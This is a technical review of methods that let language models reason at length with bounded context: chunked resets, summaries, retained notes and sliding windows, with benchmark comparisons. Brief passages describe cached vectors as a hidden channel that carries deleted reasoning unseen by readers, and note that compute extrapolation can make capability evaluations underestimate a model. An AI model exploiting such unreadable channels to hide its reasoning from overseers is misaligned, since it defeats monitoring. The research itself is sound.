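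### Why do chunked models keep improving past their training budget?

The full-context models stop improving at about the length they trained for, 8,000 or 24,000 tokens. The chunked model trained with a 24,000-token budget keeps improving up to 128,000, and it solves a few AIME 2025 problems only after about 140,000 tokens.

Aghajohari and colleagues drew these curves by letting the model write at length and then cutting each response at a series of budgets. An attempt that has already finished keeps its score at every larger budget. A rising curve therefore means that some attempts still unfinished at 24,000 tokens reach a correct answer later, but not that reasoning at 100,000 tokens is as productive as at 10,000. A flat curve means that almost no attempts succeed late, either because the model has already given its answers or because it is making no progress.

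Aghajohari and colleagues attribute the difference to what is in the model's context when it stops or continues. A full-context model's context always shows roughly how much it has written, so it learns to finish before its 24,000-token training limit, and it still does so when the limit is removed. A chunked model's context doesn't show which chunk it is in, so there always seems to be plenty of room left. They call this the "infinite budget illusion".

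They tested the idea on the model trained with full context and a 24,000-token budget, which had learned to finish within that limit and had never trained in the loop. Running it in 8,000-token chunks raised its accuracy on AIME 2025 by nearly 4 points, almost as much as all of its reinforcement learning had. They then repeated the test with 16,000-token chunks, in which the model would more often have a long stretch of reasoning in view. They write in the paper's text that the effect disappears. In the graph's caption, they write more cautiously that results keep improving with both chunk sizes and that 8,000 gives the larger gain.

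Either way, the result counts against the explanation that full-context models level off because they can't cope with contexts longer than any they trained on. If that were the cause, chunks of 16,000 tokens should have helped as much as chunks of 8,000, since 16,000 is well within this model's training range. The result doesn't rule out that the model reasons better with 8,000 tokens in view than with 16,000. Counting how often the model tries to end its answer at each chunk size would help to separate this possibility from the stopping explanation. The experiments with untrained models point towards the stopping explanation, since models with smaller contexts ended their answers less often and used more of their budget. The models that almost never finished with 2,000-token contexts may be an extreme case of the same effect.

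### Compute extrapolation

In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, Tillman (2026) calls this kind of improvement compute extrapolation, meaning that a model continues to benefit from extra computation at test time beyond the amount per task that it used in training. Other models benefit only up to that amount. He argues that compute extrapolation makes dangerous capabilities much harder to evaluate. A test that gives a model no more computation than it used in training may miss what it could do with more.

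A few unusually long training tasks could distort the comparison, so Tillman measures from a threshold, N. Tasks that each use no more than N account for 99% of all the computation spent in training. Two numbers then describe how well a model extrapolates. The ceiling is the multiple of N at which performance stops rising. The slope, p, compares the actual gain beyond N with the gain one would predict by extending the curve f fitted below N:

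performance at x = f(N) + p · [f(x) − f(N)]

If the fitted curve predicts a rise from 30% at N to 36% at 5N and the model reaches 33%, the slope is 0.5. A model that gains nothing beyond N has a slope of 0.

Delethink is a clear but small example. No training attempt exceeded 24,000 tokens, or five chunks, yet accuracy was still rising at 128,000 tokens, or 31 chunks. Each full chunk takes about the same compute, so accuracy kept rising to at least six times the compute of the longest training attempt. That comparison counts only the reinforcement learning. The original R1-Distill model had already trained with contexts of up to 32,000 tokens, and 128,000 is four times that length. Aghajohari and colleagues don't fit the kind of curve needed to estimate the slope.

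Tillman gives o1 and R1, early reasoning models from OpenAI and DeepSeek, as likely examples of models without compute extrapolation. The R1-Distill models also lack it when they reason with full context, but they improve far more when they reason in chunks, without any further training. This doesn't strictly meet Tillman's definition, which requires the same method in training and in use. It still suggests that a model's ability to use extra computation depends partly on the software around it, and Tillman expects better context management to raise both the ceiling and the slope of improvement with compute.

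### How far does "no loss" go?

Aghajohari and colleagues write in the abstract of the conference version that Delethink works on existing models from 1.5 to 30 billion parameters "with no loss in performance". That is a fair summary of the results for their best settings on these four benchmarks, but the claim is harder to extend to other models and tasks.

Chunking's advantage over full context seems to depend on how badly the model handles long reasoning. On AIME 2024, the gain is 8 to 10 points for the two smallest R1-Distill models and about 3 for the 14B model. Qwen3, whose training included very long contexts, gains essentially nothing, and GPT-OSS may lose a little. Part of this is a ceiling effect, because a model that already solves 28 of 30 problems can't gain much. But the smaller models' full-context reasoning also levels off early, which makes it an easy baseline to beat at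 128,000 tokens. Similarly, among the trained models, chunking ties with full context at 24,000 tokens, where both were trained, and wins only beyond that length, where the full-context model had no training. Full-context training with a larger budget might remove the difference, but it would take much more compute.

There is also no direct evidence that training in the loop works on large models. Aghajohari and colleagues didn't have the resources to try it. They argue that it should work because GPT-OSS and Qwen3 already solve most problems in chunks, and reinforcement learning works best when a model starts with many successful attempts to learn from. Their argument is sensible but untested. The one model they trained was also an easy starting point, since it did about as well in 8,000-token chunks as with full context before training began.

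The few independent tests from 2026 change the method in ways that limit what they can confirm. Muennighoff and colleagues ran a similar loop on Qwen3-1.7B with AIME 2025 problems and found that it could perform well, although a sliding window gave better accuracy for the time spent. They carried over only 256 tokens from a context of 4,096, or a sixteenth, whereas Delethink keeps half. In *Test-time Recursive Thinking*, whose AIME experiments use GPT-OSS 120B and the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3, Zhuang, Singh and colleagues (2026) compared their own technique with what they call Markovian Thinking. Markovian Thinking roughly matched their baseline with a 32,000-token context. With 128,000 tokens or more, it levelled off at about 93% on AIME 2025, which they attribute to old reasoning diluting the new. This fits the idea that old reasoning can be a distraction, but it doesn't replicate Delethink's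 results, because their version adds earlier answers to the context over repeated rounds instead of resuming an unfinished attempt.

The choice of benchmarks may matter more than any of this. A model can use tens of thousands of tokens exploring a competition problem, abandon most of that work, and have only a few equations worth keeping. In a small example from Muennighoff and colleagues, a model working out ((42 + 84) × 4) − 5 no longer needs the steps of the first addition once it has the sum, 126. GPQA-Diamond questions and short programming problems are similar, because the question stays in context throughout and the useful intermediate results usually fit on a page. Some other tasks build up a large set of results that all remain relevant. Aghajohari and colleagues tested chunked models on one such task, crosswords, and the models fell behind on the larger grids.

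## What changes when the model summarises its reasoning before deleting it?

Carrying over the last few thousand tokens preserves whatever the model wrote most recently, useful or not. A summary lets the model keep an equation from the start of a chunk and drop the three pages of failed algebra that followed. But the model has to write extra text, learn what to keep, and rely on a short account of working it can no longer check. Published results range from gains of more than ten points over full-context reasoning to losses of about six. Much of this variation seems to depend on how well the full-context model handled long reasoning.

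### The loop and its cost

*InftyThink* (Yan, Shen and colleagues, March 2025) introduced the basic method. The model reads the question, reasons for a few thousand tokens and then writes a summary of its progress between special markers. The software extracts the summary, clears the context and starts a new one with only the question and the summary. The model continues from there and ends the next chunk with an updated summary, which replaces the old one. When the model is ready to answer, it writes the answer in place of a summary, and the loop stops. *InftyThink* allows at most ten chunks.

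In Delethink the software cuts the reasoning at a fixed token count, but here the model chooses when to stop and summarise. If it can solve a problem in one chunk, it writes no summary.

The successor method, *InftyThink+*, uses up to 6,000 tokens of reasoning per chunk and summaries of up to 1,000. A full context holds the old summary, the reasoning and the new summary, for a total of 8,000 tokens, the same as in the main Delethink experiment. Of these, 6,000 are new reasoning, compared with 4,000 when half the context is carryover. Reasoning for 96,000 tokens therefore takes 16 chunks instead of 23, and about 510 million attention reads per head instead of 736 million. The layers that process each token separately handle about 1.3 tokens for each new token of reasoning, instead of 2.

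Summarising adds tokens that the model has to generate one at a time. Fifteen summaries of 1,000 tokens each would make this chain 16% longer.

### Teaching a model to summarise

Yan and colleagues made their training data from OpenR1-Math, a set of 220,000 maths solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. They cut each solution at sentence or paragraph breaks into pieces of at most 4,000 tokens, then had a general-purpose model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, summarise the reasoning up to each cut. Each piece became one training example, in which the model is given the question and the previous summary and learns to write the piece, followed by the next summary or, if the piece is the last, the answer. This produced 333,000 examples, only about 1.5 per solution, because 54% of the solutions were short enough to need no cut.

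The summariser can be small. When Yan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on summaries from a 1.5-billion-parameter model instead of the 70-billion one, its score fell from 26.0% to 23.6% on AIME 2024 and from 35.9% to 32.7% on GPQA-Diamond. They call the effect negligible, but it is somewhat larger than the 1 to 2 points by which repeated training runs varied. Both versions still scored well above the full-context model (16.0% and 26.5%), and the small summariser took 0.2 GPU-hours per thousand solutions instead of 6.4.

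How much of the reasoning each summary covers matters more. When Yan and colleagues had the summariser cover only the latest chunk instead of everything so far, the model's accuracy dropped to 19.5% on AIME 2024 and 29.8% on GPQA-Diamond. Each summary replaces the one before, so a result from the first chunk is lost by the third unless the second summary repeats it.

Covering everything creates a different problem, which *InftyThink+* identified in February 2026. Suppose the first piece of a solution proves that x is even, and the first summary leaves this out. The 70-billion-parameter summariser still has the first piece when it writes the second summary, so it may include that fact. The model in training is given only the first summary and the second piece, so it learns to state facts that its context doesn't support, which in use amounts to making things up. *InftyThink+* therefore gives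 the summariser only what the model will have, the previous summary and the current piece, and has it update the summary using the piece. Summaries still accumulate, but they can't contain anything that an earlier summary lost.

### Accuracy after learning by example

Yan and colleagues trained two versions of each of five models, one on the cut-up solutions and one on the originals. The second, full-context version could write up to 32,768 tokens. Each cell gives the full-context score and then the score with summaries, in percent. The last column averages over every question in GPQA-Diamond, AIME 2024 and MATH-500. Most of those questions are from MATH-500, a set of 500 mostly easier competition problems.

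| Model | GPQA-Diamond | All questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 26.5 → 35.9 | 59.5 → 65.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 43.9 → 53.0 | 74.8 → 78.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.4 → 47.5 | 68.5 → 70.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 57.4 → 59.4 | 82.1 → 82.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 63.5 → 68.2 | 85.7 → 86.9 |

The two smallest models also gained 10 and 11 points on AIME 2024. Yan and colleagues think smaller models benefit more because summaries partly make up for their limited capacity. Context length could also explain the pattern. The two smallest models belong to a maths family with a native context of about 4,000 tokens, and nearly half of the uncut training solutions are longer than that. Their full-context versions had to learn to reason at lengths the models weren't built for, while the summarising versions mostly stayed close to the lengths they were built for.

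Yan and colleagues tested part of this by rescaling the 7B model's position numbers to stretch its context to 32,000 tokens. Its full-context score on GPQA-Diamond rose to 48.3%, about half of the gain from summaries, but its AIME 2024 score fell slightly. So the short native context explains some of the advantage of summaries, but apparently not all of it. R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already been trained on long reasoning, gained less from summaries. It scored 4.6 points higher on AIME 2024 and under 1 point higher on GPQA-Diamond than the same model trained on the uncut solutions.

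Training matters more for the summary loop than for Delethink. Yan and colleagues also ran a full-context version of R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B in the loop using prompts alone. Its GPQA-Diamond score dropped from 34.7% to 26.8% when it summarised its own reasoning, and reached only 31.9% with the 70-billion-parameter model as summariser. On AIME 2024 it did slightly better than with full context. When the original R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B carried over its last tokens instead of a summary, Aghajohari and colleagues found no loss on GPQA-Diamond. Unlike a fragment of recent reasoning, a list of conclusions followed by a fresh start doesn't look much like the text a reasoning model normally continues.

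### What reinforcement learning adds

Training on examples seems to teach a model the format of a summary better than the skill of writing one. *InftyThink+* tests this by replacing every summary the reasoning model would have used with one from an outside model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct. When the reasoning model had been trained only on examples, the replacement raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 29.5% to 32.4%, so the model's own summaries were worse than a general-purpose model's. After reinforcement learning, the replacement lowered accuracy from 50.9% to 48.4%.

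The reinforcement learning resembles Delethink's, with up to five chunks per attempt and one reward shared by all of them. The model generates the reasoning, the decision to stop and summarise, and the summary itself, so training adjusts all three.

A second version also rewards finishing in fewer chunks. It multiplies the reward for a correct answer by

1 − ((n − 1)/φ)²

where n is the number of chunks used and φ is the maximum, here 5. A correct answer in one chunk earns 1, in two chunks 0.96, in three 0.84, in four 0.64 and in five 0.36. A wrong answer earns 0 however quickly it comes, so giving up early never pays. On an easy problem where every attempt succeeds, the number of chunks is all that separates one attempt from another, and training pushes towards brevity.

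The table shows accuracy after reinforcement learning, in percent, and the average time per response over these three benchmarks and MATH-500.

| Starting model | Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA-Diamond | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Full context | 38.8 | 31.0 | 29.8 | 149 |
| | Summaries | 50.9 | 35.8 | 37.5 | 100 |
| | Summaries, rewarded for fewer chunks | 44.0 | 32.9 | 35.5 | 48 |
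| Qwen3-4B-Base | Full context | 50.3 | 38.3 | 47.0 | 535 |
| | Summaries | 52.3 | 39.5 | 49.0 | 265 |
| | Summaries, rewarded for fewer chunks | 49.1 | 36.8 | 48.2 | 155 |

The speed gain carries over to the 4B model better than the accuracy gain does. Summaries halve the 4B model's response time, but its lead over full context on AIME 2024 is only 2 points, compared with 12 for the smaller model. Part of the smaller model's lead may come from thinking for longer, since it wrote about 23,000 tokens per problem with summaries and 18,000 with full context. *InftyThink+* also reports that training steps take about 225 seconds instead of 300, a reduction of a quarter, although its introduction puts the speed-up at 18.2%.

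Accuracy fell by 2 to 3 points on both AIMEs when the software, rather than the trained 1.5B model, decided when to stop and summarise, either after 5,000 tokens or at a random point between 3,000 and 6,000. Before reinforcement learning, the same interruptions lowered accuracy by only 1 to 2 points. The larger drop after training may show that the model had learned good stopping points, or only that it had become used to choosing its own.

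Resuming from a summary also appears to be a skill in itself. In another experiment, the original R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B continued the problems from the trained model's summaries, using ordinary full-context reasoning. It did worse than the trained model with the same summaries, and it gained least from the later ones.

### Keeping every note

*MEMENTO* (Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) changed the method in two ways. Its model divides its reasoning into blocks and writes a short note, or memento, after each one, but each new note joins the old ones in the context instead of replacing them. Generation also continues without a restart after each note, once the software has removed the preceding block's entries from the KV cache.

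The context isn't strictly bounded, because the notes accumulate. In the training data, a block averages about 1,150 tokens and its note 194, so the context grows about a sixth as fast as with full-context reasoning. A million tokens of reasoning would leave about 170,000 tokens of notes. Kontonis and colleagues allowed 32,000 tokens in their tests, and at that length the notes take up little room.

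The training data came from 228,000 existing reasoning traces in maths, science and code, which the open model QwQ-32B had written. Kontonis and colleagues first asked a strong language model to divide whole traces into blocks, and it did this badly. They then gave it the easier job of scoring each gap between sentences from 0 (the middle of a thought) to 3 (a change of topic), and left the division to an algorithm that maximises

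average score of the chosen gaps − 0.5 × σ/μ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the block lengths. The second term penalises uneven blocks, because without it the algorithm would often produce one huge block and several tiny ones.

Even a frontier model usually failed to write good notes on the first try. A second model call graded each note out of 10 for keeping formulas, values and methods, and only 28% of first drafts reached the pass mark of 8. One draft, for a problem about a basketball series, recorded the plan to calculate the probabilities game by game but left out the recurrence and starting value needed to do it. After up to two rounds of grading and rewriting, 92% of notes passed.

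The reported models learned from only 31,000 of the 228,000 traces. Kontonis and colleagues found that strong reasoning models did better with more passes over fewer examples. Training first kept all blocks visible so that the model could learn the format, then hid finished blocks.

The table compares each original model with two fine-tuned versions, one trained on traces with notes and one trained on the same traces without them. Accuracy is the average score, in percent, on MATH-500, GPQA-Diamond, LiveCodeBench, AIME 2026 and a group of eleven maths contests. The last column gives the peak cache on the maths contests for the original model and the model with notes.

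| Model | Original | Fine-tuned, no notes | Fine-tuned, notes | Peak cache (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 65.4 | 60.6 | 60.0 | 4.21 → 3.43 |
| Qwen3-8B | 69.2 | 66.3 | 63.0 | 2.71 → 1.08 |
| Phi-4-reasoning (14B) | 68.5 | 68.2 | 65.9 | 3.06 → 1.25 |
| Qwen3-32B | 74.7 | 72.9 | 71.2 | 3.67 → 1.74 |

After training to write notes and delete its reasoning, Qwen3-8B scores 6.3 points below the original model, and Qwen3-32B scores 3.5 points below. About half of each loss appears even without notes, because fine-tuning an already strong model on another model's traces makes it somewhat worse. Notes and deletion account for the remaining 3.3 points at 8B and 1.7 at 32B. Kontonis and colleagues conclude that larger models manage compressed context better. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from only two sizes in one family, and the 14B Phi model lost less against its original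 than Qwen3-32B did.

A separate experiment on the weaker Qwen2.5-7B suggests that the harm comes from deletion rather than from writing notes. The model scored 38.0% on AIME 2024 after ordinary reasoning training, 44.7% after learning to write notes with every block still visible, and 32.7% after the final stage, which deleted finished blocks.

Peak cache use falls by a factor of 2 to 2.5 for three of the models, much less than the sixfold compression of the text, because the peak includes the current block at full length as well as the notes. Olmo saves little because 24 of its 32 layers already use a sliding window. On one B200 processor with 240 requests, Qwen3-8B produced tokens 1.75 times as fast with notes and finished the batch 1.58 times as fast. But the method can lengthen the reasoning. On one AIME 2024 problem, the model with notes wrote 31,000 tokens, compared with 10,000 for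 the original. The model with notes had a lower peak, but its total cache use over time was twice as high.

Reinforcement learning recovered much of the lost accuracy. Qwen3-8B with notes rose from 57.3% to 64.9% on AIME 2026, close to the original model's 66.8%, and scored higher than the original on GPQA-Diamond. But the original didn't get comparable extra training, so this doesn't show that deletion no longer reduces accuracy. With accuracy as the only reward, the model also began to write fewer, longer blocks, which kept more of its reasoning in context and used more memory. Kontonis and colleagues had to cap blocks at 7,000 tokens, and the peak cache on the maths contests still grew from 1.08 to 1.48 GB.

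### What the cached vectors keep

The model writes each note while the block is still in its context, so attention mixes information from the block into the note's keys and values. The software keeps these vectors when it deletes the block. Later reasoning can therefore draw on the block through both the words of the note and the vectors stored with them, which Kontonis and colleagues call a dual information stream. The vectors are a hidden channel through which deleted reasoning can affect later reasoning without being visible to someone who reads the remaining text.

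To measure how much the vectors matter, Kontonis and colleagues ran the same trained Qwen3-8B in two modes on AIME 2024. In the normal mode it scored 66.1%. In the other mode it still wrote each note with the block in view, but the software then discarded the cache and recomputed it from the question and the notes alone. This kept the words of the notes but removed the information their vectors had carried from the blocks. Accuracy fell 15.3 points, to 50.8%. The second figure comes from 8 attempts per problem instead of 64, but the gap is much larger than the noise.

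The result is direct evidence that this model depends on the vectors. It is less direct evidence for Kontonis and colleagues' reading, that methods which restart from text lose something important. The model trained with the vectors throughout and never practised working from the words alone, so its notes never had to be complete. Models that train with restarts have to put everything they need into the text, and the results for Delethink and *InftyThink+* show that they can do well that way. Retraining the same model with recomputed caches would show how much of the 15 points comes from a real limit of text.

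In a second experiment, Kontonis and colleagues tested whether the vectors hold specific facts. They inserted a random five-digit passcode into the second block of real reasoning traces and ran the model over the traces with finished blocks hidden. They then trained a small neural network to guess the digits from the cached vectors of a single note. Random guessing would get 10% of digits right.

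| Note examined | Could it attend to the passcode? | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | No, it comes before the passcode | 10% | 10% |
| Second | Yes | 65.2% | 71.2% |
| Third | No, the block was already hidden | 26.7% | 23.0% |

The second note's words had nothing to do with the passcode, yet the network could recover most of the digits from its vectors. The third note could get the information only from those vectors, and some of it still came through. The network recovered 27% of the digits from the third note's vectors, so it would rarely recover a whole passcode. The signal is therefore real but weak after one step, and it is mainly in the deeper layers. In Qwen3-8B, accuracy on the third note was 10.8% in the fourth layer, barely above chance, and 26.5% in the last.

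Models don't seem to learn to exploit the leak. Kontonis and colleagues found the same pattern in a toy transformer with four layers, where it was still slightly above chance seven blocks later. It stayed at about the same strength while training raised the model's accuracy on its task from 77% to 95%. Any method that keeps vectors computed while the deleted text was still in context should have the same leak.

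Other methods rely entirely on this channel. They write no summary and instead compress each stretch of reasoning into a few special tokens whose cached vectors carry the state. Kontonis and colleagues point out that such a state can't be read.

### A summary or the last tokens?

A summary can draw on the whole chunk and takes up less of the next context than the last m tokens do, but each new summary can lose information. If a summary keeps a given fact 95% of the time, the fact has a 46% chance of surviving 15 summaries in a row. At 99%, the chance is 86%. Notes that stay in the context avoid this repeated copying, but they make the context keep growing.

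A mistake in a summary can do more harm than an omission. When a model carries over its recent reasoning, a wrong equation comes with at least some of its working, so the model may notice the mistake. A summary tends to keep the equation and drop the working. Kontonis and colleagues told their note-writing model not to repair errors or derive anything new, which prevents invented results but also means that a wrong value can go into the note as a finding. *InftyThink+* warns that one poor early summary can ruin everything after it. None of these experiments measures how often that happens, for example by planting an error in a summary and counting how many attempts recover.

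Muennighoff and colleagues also tried summaries in their untrained comparison on AIME 2025, limiting them to 256 tokens, the same as the last-token carryover. Summaries also reached good accuracy, but took longer than a sliding window to do so, partly because the model has to write them. This is weak evidence about trained summarisers, whose summaries could be up to four times as long in *InftyThink+*. Untrained summarising was sensitive to instructions. Adding a worked example to the prompt raised accuracy from 23.2% to 26.4%, and the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts from 33% to 53%.

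Even a good summary helps only if the model uses it. In one of Muennighoff and colleagues' examples, the task is to find r² + s², where r and s are the parallel sides of an isosceles trapezoid with an area of 72 and an inscribed circle of radius 3. The model worked out the sides correctly and wrote in its summary that it needed to compute r² + s² with r = 12 + 6√3 and s = 12 − 6√3. That takes one line of arithmetic and gives 504. In the new context, the model instead started by restating facts about trapezoids with inscribed circles and set out to derive the sides again.

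Muennighoff and colleagues write that the model seemingly ignored its summary, or perhaps used it without mentioning it. The prompt may have encouraged the repetition, since it introduced the summary as earlier reasoning that might be useful but could be wrong. Because the model had no working to inspect, one way to check the sides was to derive them again. Carrying over the last 256 tokens didn't prevent the repetition either. On the same question, the model that did this resumed in the middle of a check, computed 504 and then repeated the whole derivation before answering.

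## Can old reasoning be dropped token by token instead?

In the trapezoid example, the model repeated its work after a restart, whether it was given a summary or its own last tokens. A sliding window has no restarts, because old tokens drop out one at a time. On contest maths and science questions, a small model with a window of about 8,000 tokens matches full-context reasoning at roughly twice the speed. Developers can also build the window into the model, and with enough reinforcement learning such models come close to full attention on maths. But most laboratories that have tried to replace full attention have kept it in some layers.

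### Keeping the question and the latest tokens

Muennighoff and colleagues introduced Prefix Sliding in August 2026. It keeps the prefix (the instructions and question) and the last W tokens of reasoning in the cache, and deletes everything in between. With 40 tokens of instructions, a 60-token question and a window of 4,096 tokens, the cache never holds more than 4,196 tokens.

The idea came from looking at where a model's attention goes. In a full-context attempt by Qwen3-1.7B at an AIME 2025 problem, much of the attention fell on the first four tokens. Because attention weights must add up to one, models learn to put spare weight on the opening tokens, called attention sinks. The rest of the question and the marker that opens the reasoning also received more attention than most of the reasoning did. Attention then declined through the trace and rose sharply over the most recent tokens.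 These are averages over all layers and heads for one problem, so a few heads may still occasionally depend on tokens from the middle.

With a sliding window, no token passes through the model twice. For each new token, a window of 8,000 tokens makes as many attention reads as Delethink does at its usual settings, but puts one token through the other layers instead of two. The model also always sees 8,000 tokens of recent reasoning, whereas Delethink leaves it only 4,000 after every reset. But the sliding window's cache is always full. Delethink's cache holds about 6,000 tokens on average while the model writes, so the processor fetches a quarter less from it.

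As with the notes in *MEMENTO*, the cached vectors can carry information from deleted tokens. DeLise and Cromelin (2026), in *Thinking Outside the Box*, found this effect strongest in two models designed with sliding-window layers.

As the window moves, the software can either renumber the surviving tokens, which means reapplying position information to the cached keys, or let the position numbers keep rising and reuse the keys as they are. Muennighoff and colleagues found no significant difference between the two on AIME 2025 with a window of 2,048 tokens, so they let the numbers rise, which takes less computation. The Delethink experiments had raised the suspicion that restarting the numbering makes models with tiny contexts less likely to finish. But small windows also make Qwen3-1.7B write much more, even though its numbering never restarts, so the numbering is probably not the main cause.

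### Training on the end of a trace

In reinforcement learning, the trainer must reprocess each attempt to work out how to adjust the weights. For attempts of several hundred thousand tokens, this can exhaust the processor's memory. With a sliding window, late tokens depend very little on distant ones, so the trainer can work from only part of the attempt.

A model with windowed attention can still depend on tokens outside the window. Each layer can pass information forward by up to one window, so in theory a model with L layers can reach back about L × W tokens, where W is the window size. With 28 layers and a window of 2,048, that is about 57,000 tokens. But the information fades along the way, and Muennighoff and colleagues put the practical reach at around 1.5 windows.

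Their example is a trace of 100,000 tokens written with a 2,048-token window. The trainer receives only the last 8,192 tokens. It uses the first 6,144 of these as background and adjusts the weights to make the final 2,048 more or less likely, depending on the reward.

To check how much background the trainer needs, they compared the probabilities it computed for the final 2,048 tokens with the model's probabilities when it generated them. With no background, the mismatch (the KL divergence) was above 0.1. It fell sharply with 2,048 tokens of background and slightly further with 6,144, but adding more made little difference.

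So the trainer can score the last stretch accurately, but in this example the update uses only 2% of the attempt. If the attempt succeeded because of an idea at token 20,000, the update doesn't directly make that idea more likely. Delethink, by contrast, trains on every chunk. Training on endings may also improve earlier reasoning, since the same weights produce both, and most attempts are much shorter than 100,000 tokens. Muennighoff and colleagues also describe a version that processes the whole trace in pieces, and say that much longer runs may need it.

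Two experiments compared Prefix Sliding with full-context training. In a short run with R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and a window of 8,192 tokens, the two methods performed comparably at the same sequence length. The other experiment gave both methods nearly the same memory. Full-context attempts were capped at 8,192 tokens, while Prefix Sliding had a window of 8,192 and could keep going. Prefix Sliding produced much longer reasoning and earned higher rewards. This is a fair test for someone with a fixed amount of memory, but it doesn't show that a model learns better with a window. Before any of this training, Qwen3-1.7B already averages about 19,000 tokens on AIME 2025 with full context, so a cap of 8,192 would stop many attempts at hard problems before they reached an answer.

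### Accuracy and speed by window size

The most useful results are for Qwen3-1.7B without training for the window. Accuracy is a percentage averaged over 64 attempts, and the average number of tokens per attempt is in brackets. The speeds are for a batch of 1,024 sequences on one H100.

| Window | AIME 2025 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Tokens per second at 32,000 | At 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 27.7 (47,643) | 35.9 (30,107) | 89.8 (9,310) | 8,973 | 8,737 |
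| 4,096 | 33.9 (29,943) | 37.0 (16,707) | 91.5 (7,069) | 5,479 | 5,224 |
| 8,192 | 35.8 (19,373) | 38.0 (13,605) | 91.4 (6,229) | 3,291 | 2,788 |
| 16,384 | 35.3 (19,872) | 38.2 (14,378) | 91.5 (6,160) | 2,441 | 1,420 |
| Full context | 34.2 (19,158) | 37.6 (11,403) | 91.7 (6,056) | 1,477 | 448 |

With windows of 4,096 tokens or more, accuracy stays within 2 points of full context on all three benchmarks. LiveCodeBench is an exception and needs a much larger window. The MATH-500 column is weak evidence about the two largest windows, because the average attempt finishes before the window drops any tokens.

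Muennighoff and colleagues write that Prefix Sliding does better because it produces more tokens in the same thinking time, "not because each token it generates is better". The table suggests that each token helps less when the window is small. With a window of 4,096, the model needs 56% more tokens than with full context to reach about the same score on AIME. With 2,048, it writes two and a half times as many and still scores 6.5 points lower.

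These extra tokens cancel much of the speed gain. An attempt takes roughly 13 seconds of processor time with full context and between 5 and 6 seconds with each of the three smallest windows, estimated by dividing the average AIME length by the speed at 32,000 tokens. The model generates tokens almost three times as fast with the 2,048-token window as with the 8,192-token one, but each attempt with the smaller window takes about as much processor time and is less likely to succeed. For this model and benchmark, 8,192 looks like the best choice. The paper's headline figure for Prefix Sliding is a threefold speedup with the same performance, a little more than this estimate gives.

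The speed advantage grows with length. The 4,096-token window is 3.7 times as fast as full context at 32,000 tokens and nearly 12 times as fast at 128,000. The gain is small for short responses. HealthBench, a set of medical questions, took the model about 2,100 tokens per question, so a 2,048-token window rarely had to move.

### Against resets and summaries

In Muennighoff and colleagues' comparison on AIME 2025, Prefix Sliding gave better accuracy for the time spent than restarting from the last 256 tokens (a form of Delethink) or from a short summary. Each method had 4,096 tokens of context and up to 262,144 tokens of thinking. Accuracy with a plain sliding window stopped improving early because that method doesn't keep the question in context.

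The result for the last-tokens method depends heavily on its carryover of 256 tokens. Delethink would normally carry over 2,048 tokens here, and small R1-Distill models often did better with larger carryovers at about this context size.

Muennighoff and colleagues chose to carry over 256 tokens after trying five sizes with a 2,048-token context and a single reset. That size gave 60.8% on MATH-500 and 4.2% on AIME 2025, while 1,024 tokens gave 54.6% and 2.4%. But with only one reset, a larger carryover leaves less room for new reasoning, so the model could write 3,840 tokens in total with the smaller carryover and only 3,072 with the larger. Most AIME attempts presumably ran out of room at these lengths, so the test is weak evidence about which carryover is best over 60 or more resets. Muennighoff and colleagues acknowledge that the best value may differ in the longer setup.

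The comparison supports Prefix Sliding as the simplest method to apply to an existing model, with one setting to choose. It doesn't show that Prefix Sliding beats a well-tuned Delethink or methods that train the model for resets, and it used only one model, with 1.7 billion parameters.

*Random Attention* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence that keeping the question in the cache matters most. It tested several rules for choosing which cache entries to keep, including the policy used by Prefix Sliding. Each rule could keep 1,024 entries per head for MATH-500 and 2,048 for GPQA-Diamond, about a quarter of a typical trace. The random rule keeps the question and a random selection of everything else. The table gives accuracy in percent.

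| Model and benchmark | Full cache | Recent tokens only | Question and recent tokens | Question and random tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | 93.9 | 24.6 | 84.3 | 87.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, GPQA-Diamond | 56.2 | 9.3 | 51.9 | 53.0 |
| Phi-4-reasoning, MATH-500 | 92.2 | 66.5 | 88.4 | 91.0 |
| Phi-4-reasoning, GPQA-Diamond | 70.7 | 32.3 | 65.8 | 67.8 |

Keeping the question recovers most of the loss. Once the question is kept, even a random selection of old tokens does slightly better than an unbroken stretch of recent ones. Wang and colleagues attribute this to models restating the values they are using, so that some copy usually survives. The exception is a fact that appears once and is needed much later. When the team planted a passcode early in a trace, random selection never preserved it.

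The windows reduced accuracy more here than in Muennighoff and colleagues' table, by 4 to 10 points. One likely reason is that the windows were smaller. Another is that Wang and colleagues stopped attempts at 32,768 tokens, so a model that needed more tokens because of its small window couldn't always generate them.

### Training a model around its window

Prefix Sliding adds a window to a model that learned to reason without one. In *Architecture-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning Makes Sliding-Window Attention Competitive in Math Reasoning*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) instead trained models with the window in place. They replaced full attention in every layer of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with a window of about 2,000, 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, trained the model on 42 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text, and then applied reinforcement learning with attempts of up to 64,000 tokens. These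 models have no protected prefix, so the question eventually falls outside the window.

The table gives average accuracy over five maths benchmarks, in percent. The last column is the share of correct AIME 2024 solutions that were longer than the window, measured after 900 steps of reinforcement learning.

| Window | After training on examples | After 900 steps | After similar training time | Best checkpoint in 2,500 steps | Correct solutions longer than window |
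|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 48.6 | 65.9 | 65.9 | 68.1 | |
| 8,000 | 42.5 | 65.5 | 66.6 | 68.6 | 43% |
| 4,000 | 39.6 | 63.5 | 66.0 | 68.2 | 79% |
| 2,000 | 30.8 | 59.6 | 63.4 | 63.4 | 99.8% |

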